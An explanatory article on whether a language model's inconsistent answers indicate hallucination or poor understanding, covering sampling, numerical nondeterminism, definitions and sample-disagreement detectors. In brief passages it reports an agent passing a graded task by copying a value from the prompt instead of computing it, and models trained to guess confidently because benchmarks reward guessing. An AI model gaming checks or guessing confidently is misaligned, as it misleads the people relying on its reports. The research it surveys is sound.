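# Whether inconsistent output from a language model indicates hallucination or lack of understanding

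## What counts as inconsistency, hallucination and understanding

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and answers a question by writing a likely continuation of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The same model can give different answers to the same question or to two wordings of it, and its answers to related questions can contradict each other. Many people take this inconsistency as a sign that the model is making things up or does not understand the subject. Whether they are right depends on what caused the inconsistency and on what "hallucination" and "understanding" mean, since researchers use both words in several ways.

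*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model what the cancer drug Sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The two answers name different mutations of the same protein, and a doctor who asked only once would not see that the model's answer varies.

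A model may give inconsistent answers because it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three dates, "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on false answers about such facts after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. The share of these facts that the model answers falsely should be at least the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. They argue that later tuning does not fix this because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess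 can only raise the score.

Another explanation is that the model has stored the fact but retrieves it unreliably. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when the prompt contained the text that originally preceded them. When asked plain questions about the same facts, in several forms and without intermediate reasoning, they failed on at least one form for 25–33% of the facts. If so, a model that gives the wrong letter in the Sotorasib answer may still have stored the right one.

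The difference may instead come from sampling. The program picks its words partly at random, so on one run it may have drawn the less likely letter.

These explanations are hard to distinguish by looking only at a model's output. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) point out that a model that has trouble producing a fact it has stored and a model that is merely guessing do similar harm through their inconsistency. They measure the inconsistency without trying to determine whether the model knows the fact. Sampling is not a full alternative to the other two explanations because of how models produce text.

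### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

There are two basic ways to select the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so nothing depends on chance. Lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on natural language processing, describe it as an approximation to finding the most probable output as a whole. It can miss that output because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A number called the random seed fixes the sequence of draws.

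Temperature, written *T*, controls how spread out the draws are. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that after "KRAS G12" a model gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" a probability of 0.4. At *T* = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.5, the formula squares them to get 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.31. At *T* = 2, it takes their square roots, which rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45. At *T* = 0.1, "C" has a probability of about 0.98, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

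Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. In the example, greedy decoding would give "C" every time, so the model would look perfectly consistent even though its probabilities were still split 60/40. Sampling therefore explains why two runs differ, but not why the model put 40% of its probability on a wrong letter. Guessing or poor retrieval could explain that. Some splits don't matter, such as one between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which is why Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings.

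### Four kinds of inconsistency

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for inconsistency, hallucination or understanding. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that researchers tend to define consistency to suit their own study, define it very broadly or not define it at all. Some of the definitions contradict each other. The review separates logical consistency, which is tested using formal logic, from informal kinds such as applying the same moral norm in similar situations. Sorting inconsistencies by what the experimenter holds fixed and what varies is more useful for working out what they indicate.

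Rerun variation is a difference between outputs when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. The birthday and Sotorasib cases are both examples. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate this inconsistency by making the model output tokens it normally wouldn't.

Rewording variation is a change in a model's output when the prompt's words, format or order change but its meaning does not. To rule out randomness in sampling, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding in *Same Question, Different Answers*, so any changed answer had to come from the changed wording. Keeping the meaning fixed is difficult. A paraphrase that slightly alters the question may have a different correct answer, so the researchers put every paraphrase through two automatic checks for equivalence before using it.

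In a test for non-smooth response, the experimenter makes a small change to the task itself, such as changing a number in a sum or adding an irrelevant clause, but keeps the type of problem and the solution method the same. The response is non-smooth if the output changes greatly after a change that should matter little or not at all. This test takes more judgement than the other designs because a small change to a task sometimes should change the answer completely. For example, "Is 17 prime?" and "Is 18 prime?" differ by one digit but have opposite answers. The experimenter therefore has to know how the correct answer changes with the task before treating a large change in output as a fault.

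A model is incoherent when its answers to different but logically linked questions cannot all be right, given the same facts. It might affirm both a statement and its negation, or hold that A implies B and B implies C but deny that A implies C. Failing to answer one of the questions is not enough. Calderon and colleagues mention that a model can state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and yet be unable to answer which famous band played its first gig there. The model contradicts itself if it names another band, but if it replies "I don't know", it only has a gap in its knowledge.

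When a question has one right answer and a model gives conflicting answers, at least one of them is wrong, whatever caused the conflict. If the most frequent answer appears in six runs out of ten, at most six of the ten are correct. Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum number of correct answers, since ten identical answers can all be wrong.

### What researchers mean by hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage in a summary that the original document does not support, even if the passage is true. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to mean fluent text that is false about the world.

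The same answer can count as a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on factual questions might not, because it is true.

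The usual division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination has a similar problem. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds something the source cannot confirm. Its example of the intrinsic kind is naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. Its example of the extrinsic kind is an answer that names the right author but adds that the manuscript was complete in 1797, a detail that is missing from the source and may well be true. Kalai and colleagues, however, apply "extrinsic" to output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so an extrinsic hallucination in their sense would rarely be true.

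In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter definition, in which a hallucination is an incorrect answer given without any expression of doubt. A wrong answer phrased as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1 January" would not count. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Of these, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a given text, and 4% as output that contradicts itself within a single response. Inconsistency is hallucination by definition only under the last of these, and any link between the two under the other definitions has to be shown with evidence.

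"Confident" in this definition describes the wording of an answer, not the probabilities behind it. The model stated each of the three birthdays without qualification, although the variation across runs suggests that no single date was by far the most probable. A model's answers can therefore all be confident in this sense and still be inconsistent with one another.

Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions. An evaluator must first specify a reference world (a document, a database, the facts of history) and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. This settles the Sherlock Holmes dispute, because the two researchers had chosen different reference worlds. But Liu and colleagues also describe hallucination as inaccurate *internal* world modelling, which their test does not establish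 because it only compares the output's claims with an outside standard. A model with an accurate internal representation would also fail the test if random sampling happened to produce a false claim.

The sense used from here on is a broad one: a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as though it were true.

### The clash over "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in memory, but they use it in nearly opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the model learned a common misconception. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no equivalent phrasing, instruction or decoding setting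 corrects. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after experiments in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that it was Noah.

Farquhar and colleagues' standard example of a confabulation is a model that answers a question about Sotorasib with G12D on one run and G12C on another. Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, the same wrong answer is a semantic illusion and cannot be a confabulation, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses "confabulation" more broadly for all false content that a system presents confidently, and also covers output that strays from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements. Ganesh and colleagues avoid the word, partly because it makes models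 sound human.

A variable error is a wrong answer that changes, sometimes to the right one, in at least one rerun or rewording of the question. A persistent error is a wrong answer that stays the same in every rerun and rewording tried. Ganesh and colleagues found one of each on the same medical question, about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When they shuffled the order of the multiple-choice options, the model Llama3-8B switched between answers, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy.

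The birthday case is hard to classify. It is a variable error because the answers change, but none of the three was right, and if no rewording ever produced the true date, Kim and colleagues would classify it as confabulation. Their category is therefore somewhat wider than persistent error. Like persistent error, it depends on how much testing is done, because one more paraphrase may produce the right answer and permanently remove a question from the category.

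### A working sense of understanding

An internal model of a task is whatever inside a system produces its answers across the range of cases the task covers. In the working sense, a system understands a task if it has an internal model that gives right answers across those cases. For example, a program that has memorised every sum up to 20 + 20 answers correctly within that table but cannot answer 57 + 68, while a program that carries digits correctly can do both. A claim that a system understands a task has to state the range of cases, because the memorising program does cover its own small table.

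Calderon and colleagues apply much the same idea to single facts. They count a model as knowing a fact only if it passes all four of their questions about it, two in each direction (from the band to the club, and from the club to the band). They sample eight answers to each question at temperature 1, and the model passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A model could therefore get three of the eight wrong on every rerun question and still count as knowing the fact, but it would not count if it failed when the question was asked in a particular way or direction.

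Some philosophers use stronger senses of understanding. Some require that a system's words connect to the things they stand for through more than their relations to other words, and some require conscious experience. Whether a model's answers vary has much less bearing on whether it meets these requirements.

Even in the working sense, a system can be consistent without understanding. A program that replied "01-01" to every question about a birthday would be perfectly consistent but would have no useful internal model of the subject. One wrong answer within the range also does not by itself show that the internal model is bad, because a system may be able to do something under good conditions and still fail on a given occasion. Linguists call this the difference between competence and performance.

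## Running the same prompt again: sampling and numerical noise

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the two possible one-token answers to a question. If the same model is run twice at temperature 1 with these same probabilities, the chance that the two answers differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The factor of 2 is there because either answer can come first.

At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and two runs disagree about 26% of the time. Under greedy decoding they should never disagree. With any number of possible answers, the chance that two runs disagree is one minus the chance that they match:

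$$P(\text{disagree}) = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent whether or not the more probable answer is right. If it is right, accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, and then to 100% under greedy decoding. If the less probable answer is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 16%, and then to 0%.

Even a small chance of a different answer produces variation over enough runs. If a model gives its top answer with a probability of 0.95, two runs disagree about 10% of the time, and ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one other answer. A single long answer also involves many draws, one for each token. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of departing from its most probable token, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 tokens. Two long answers will therefore rarely match word for word, even when they make the same claims.

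### When several answers are right

A 42% rate of disagreement is fine if the question is "Name a country that borders Spain" and the two answers are France and Portugal. It may also be reasonable for "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. If the question is about Kalai's birthday and the answers are two different dates, the disagreement reflects ignorance. The formula gives 42% in all three cases because it uses only the probabilities, which is a problem for hallucination detectors that compare samples.

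In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured how much answers vary when many could be acceptable. In July 2026 they sent 200 questions that call for a list to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with 50 runs per question for each system and each of two countries. Two responses to the same request listed different items first 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both of those items appeared in both lists. Lists were more stable for objective questions than for subjective ones, by about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale of ranking similarity.

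The researchers did not check whether the answers were right. One prompt asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time. Perplexity named the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. Stable answers can therefore differ completely between systems without any of them being wrong.

These systems also search the web, so different search results may explain some of the variation. They can't explain all of it, because pairs of ChatGPT responses with the same search query and the same cited sites still had an average similarity of only 0.82.

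### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A model computes the score of every token from a huge number of such sums.

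Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, can add the same numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size affects how the GPU divides up each sum, and it depends on how many other people are using the server. A user cannot see this, so the same prompt can produce different text for no visible reason. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this explanation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), by Yuan, Li and colleagues, gives another common explanation, that GPUs do many calculations in parallel and whichever finishes first enters the sum first. Horace He disputes this, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

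Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. At temperature 0, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The 8 "New York City" responses can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct responses, so at least 72 came from later differences among the other 992.

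The company then replaced the GPU's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a test with a smaller model, an improved version of this fix increased the time for 1,000 responses from 26 seconds to 42. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that, even with the fix, results still depend on the type of GPU.

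Two outputs can differ in text and still give the same answer. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 256 school maths problems in batches of 16, then in batches of 8. With ordinary greedy decoding, about six of the final answers (2.3%) changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, depending on the model and test. For comparison, two answers sampled from Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.7 differed in correctness 6.6% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Two different wrong answers count as agreement in these correctness figures, so the answers may have varied more.

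Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, can be much more sensitive to numerical noise. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, the score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. The standard deviation was under 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at such length. When the researchers used 32 bits for each number instead of 16, the variation in both scores almost disappeared.

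Some of this sensitivity may come from length limits. Jones ran three reasoning models twice with sampling, using the same random draw at each step but a different batch layout, and 10–22% of their answers changed. All 132 changes were on problems where the model hit a length limit in at least one run, and no answer changed on the 477 problems finished within the limits in both runs. But when Jones raised the limit for one model, 17% of its sampled answers still changed, so the rate for reasoning that runs to completion remains unknown.

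### Why rounding matters only when the margin is small

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in token probabilities. They ran four open models 50 times per configuration, on four types of GPU and with several batch sizes. Rounding shifted the raw scores of likely and unlikely tokens by similar amounts. It noticeably changed probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 but had very little effect on those near 0 or 1.

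The reason lies in how a model converts scores into probabilities. With two tokens whose scores are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

$$p_1=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

This probability depends only on $z_1-z_2$, which is the margin when the first token leads. If rounding adds 0.1 to this difference, a probability of 0.50 rises to about 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to about 0.991.

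Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. If rounding can move each score by at most δ, the top two tokens can swap places only if the margin between their scores is no more than 2δ. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which one run assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", a margin of about 0.125. Another run assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know", which reversed the order, and the two outputs diverged. The 60/40 split between "C" and "D" in the Sotorasib example has a margin of about 0.41, so a shift of 0.125 would not reverse it.

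*Accelerating the Mitigation* describes the gaps at such splits as a fraction of a percent. That fits the second run in this example but not the first, where the gap was almost six percentage points. How small the gap must be for numerical noise to change the output depends on the precision of the calculations and the hardware.

### Rounding errors that vanish or grow

A model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and a rounding error in an early layer can disappear or grow in later ones. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and they describe three regimes.

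In the stable regime, the change is so small that rounding erases it, and the output is exactly the same. How small it must be depends on the prompt. In the chaotic regime, a somewhat larger change survives rounding, later layers amplify it, and rounding errors dominate the result. In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough for its effect to outweigh the rounding errors, so the output depends on the change itself.

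When the researchers increased a change in tiny steps, most steps had no effect on the model's final internal representation, and a few produced small, sudden jumps. The measured instability averaged in the hundreds of thousands or millions because it divides each jump by the tiny step size. "Chaotic" therefore does not mean that the output usually changes a lot.

To find out when such jumps could change the next word, Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered its internal representation until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then tested a grid of points around that representation, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and recorded which of the two tokens scored higher at each. The higher-scoring token differed in 15.4–16.3% of pairs of adjacent grid cells, and the grid broke up into roughly 780–870 separate regions.

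This experiment shows how unpredictable the choice can be at a near-tie, but not how often ordinary prompts produce one. The researchers moved the model to the near-tie themselves, and they say the top token should normally have a clear lead. The result therefore does not mean the model is unsure of the capital of France, or that 15% of repeated runs would give a different answer.

Their measurements on unaltered prompts are more relevant. The average margin for the next token was between 0.54 and 0.98, and it stayed at or above 0.50 after tiny changes to the representation. A margin of 0.54 makes the first choice about 1.7 times as probable as the second. Individual prompts could still have near-ties despite these averages, which cover only the first token of the reply. A long reply has hundreds of later tokens at which a near-tie could occur.

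Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical chaos explains many failures in systems where several models work together. They did not test this, and such systems can fail for many other reasons.

### What a change at temperature zero reveals

A busy server can change a model's output only if the model's scores for two options were close enough for numerical noise to reverse their order. If two greedy runs split between "Queens" and "New York City", the two continuations must have had similar scores at that point, and sampling at temperature 1 would produce both fairly often. Even a change caused by hardware is therefore some evidence about how the model ranks its options. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out that sampling can change an answer wherever the model is less than certain, whereas the variation left at temperature 0 affects only the few items where two options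 are nearly tied.

The ranking doesn't show whether a continuation is true. Both continuations about Feynman were true, but a model could be just as evenly split between two false dates, or between a true date and a false one. A stable answer at temperature 0 also isn't necessarily much more probable than the alternatives, since rounding would probably never reverse even the 60/40 Sotorasib split.

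The token at which two runs first differ may have little to do with the final answer. For example, one response to a maths problem might begin "I know" and another "I have". The model then continues from different words and may reach different solutions. Different solutions are better evidence of a weak grasp of the problem than the first differing token, because that choice of wording should not affect the result. However, a length limit can produce the same pattern.

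### Rerun variation in recent models and agents

Recent models vary widely in how consistently they answer short questions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used models to simulate 340 survey respondents, with ten identical runs for each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both. These scores don't measure whether the answers matched those of the real respondents.

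In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the total scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini varied by only 0.2–1.6 percentage points over five runs of a project management exam. Total scores can stay similar even when individual answers change, because a newly right answer to one question offsets a newly wrong answer to another.

Variation is larger in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of an agent's results on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The researchers tested 15 models and found that reliability,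 which includes consistency as well as how well an agent copes with changed conditions and predicts its own failures, had improved much less than accuracy.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs of each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line. The share of tasks with both passes and failures ranged from 27% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42% for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set of professional tasks, 18–46% of tasks, depending on the model, received different grades (pass, partial or fail) across runs.

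An agent that usually passes a task can still fail it once in five runs, so these percentages are not the share of tasks on which the agents were guessing. If an agent passes with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that five runs include both outcomes is $1-p^5-(1-p)^5$, which is 41% at $p = 0.9$. In practice, the variation was concentrated in certain tasks. When Opus 5.5 passed a Terminal-Bench task on its first run but failed it on another, it passed an average of only 2.7 runs out of five. The percentages are also uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sediqin and colleagues found variation on 25% of 87 professional tasks in one set of runs, but on 46% of 50 tasks drawn from the same group in another.

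An agent's environment can change between runs, as well as its output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that results still varied at temperature 0, partly because of the agents' environments. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) separates this randomness from two other sources of variation, ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plan. The combined effect can be large. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, more than all the differences between configurations.

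Mixed results on the same task can reflect a gap between what a model can do and what it does on a given run. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in a set on each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time. Sol could solve the other eight of those 24, but not reliably.

An occasional pass does not prove competence. Sediqin and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol passed a task on classifying genetic variants by copying from the prompt a value it was supposed to compute. In five more runs, it passed three times and failed twice.

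## Disagreement between samples as a test for hallucination

Since 2023, researchers have tested for hallucination by sampling several answers to the same question at a temperature above zero and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. The method assumes that a model that has stored a fact will keep producing it, while one that is guessing will produce different answers.

### Why a guess should vary

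Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect false statements from a language model. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Half of their imaginary test consists of true statements and half of random, plausible errors. To give a language model this test, they count a statement as "judged true" if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false output then has a lower bound that depends on its error rate on the test:

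$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability under the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from adding up two kinds of mistake. Suppose the model classifies a share *f* of the errors as true. It generates each of these with probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share *f* of its output. Suppose it also classifies some true statements as false, and these make up a share *m* of the training data. A calibrated model must assign a total probability of about *m* to the statements below the threshold. True statements can account for very little of this, so most of it goes to false ones. The false output is therefore roughly *f*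 + *m*. The error rate on the test is half that, because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

The same reasoning gives the full version of the bound on birthdays and other facts without a pattern. If *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *w* is the number of wrong answers available for each question and *N* is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

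$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

For birthdays, *w* is 364. With *s* at 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model should be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the bound falls to about 8%. Facts seen once matter because of an estimator that Alan Turing devised. It uses the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

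These bounds concern how much false output a model produces, and predicting that the output will vary requires a further step. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability almost evenly over the year. Two samples would then agree about once in 365 attempts.

Training after this stage can weaken the link. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined reward guessing. On these tests, a model scores best by always giving its most probable answer, even if that answer is only slightly more likely than the others. Training for such tests could therefore produce guesses that never change. In OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only above a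 stated confidence *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

Errors can vary between samples even when the model isn't missing a fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The right answer is 1, and the model needed no outside fact to find it. They attribute the error to a poor model of the task, partly because the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and counts correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data, and there is no reason to expect these errors to vary between samples.

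### Checking an answer against other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turned this expectation into a detector that needs only a model's text. In the paper's example, Lionel Messi probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model should give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a …". Many professions are plausible after "John Smith is a …", so different samples should name different ones.

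The method generates one main response, then samples more responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the main response against them. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of checking. The most accurate one uses a language model, prompted to answer whether a sample supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all samples, so a sentence with 15 "no" answers and 5 "yes" answers scores 0.75. Another version uses a smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another.

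To test the detector, they had GPT-3, then a leading model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators rated 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences seriously inaccurate, 33.1% slightly inaccurate and 27.0% accurate. The researchers drew 20 samples per passage at temperature 1 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score 73.0, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. The prompt version scored 93.4, and the best detector based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5.

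The researchers also checked the sentences against the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This scored 93.6, hardly better than checking them against GPT-3's own samples. The difference was larger on a harder task, finding the seriously inaccurate sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up. On this task, checking against the samples scored 53.2, checking against Wikipedia scored 65.3, and flagging sentences at random scored 29.7. Disagreement between samples was good at identifying passages that GPT-3 had made up, but it missed many of the false sentences in partly accurate ones.

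### Counting meanings instead of wordings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy so that differences in wording alone would not count as disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. The calculation has three steps.

First, the program samples several answers to one question, usually ten. Second, it groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", although the word "Paris" alone would entail nothing. A language model makes these judgements, and each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group. Third, the program computes the entropy of the groups:

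$$SE=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group *c*. The standard version works this out from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group and performs about as well. It needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The groups' shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, using natural logarithms. The entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers differed, and 0 if they were identical, even if all ten were wrong. The 7–2–1 split has an entropy of 0.80 whichever group is right, or if none is.

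Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the benefit of grouping answers by meaning with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little the answers differ in meaning.

### The original results

Both teams reported AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The share of errors a detector catches depends on where the user sets the threshold, so an AUROC of 0.8 does not mean that it catches 80% of them.

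Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. With the 30-billion-parameter version, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone scored 0.79, so most of the signal on that dataset came from the number of different answers.

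Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google queries and school maths problems. They withheld the supporting passages that came with some of these datasets because the models made too few mistakes when given them. For each question, they graded one answer sampled at temperature 0.1 and measured entropy over ten more sampled at temperature 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state.

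These results are good evidence that disagreement and error were correlated in models of that period. But even at 0.79, ranking a right answer against a wrong one by disagreement puts them in the wrong order about one time in five.

### What the method leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only confabulations, their word for arbitrary errors. It is not meant to detect learned misconceptions, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They say the method does not guarantee factual accuracy, so an answer with low entropy can still be false. The section "Wrong answers that stay the same, right answers that change" describes later tests of how often low entropy is misleading.

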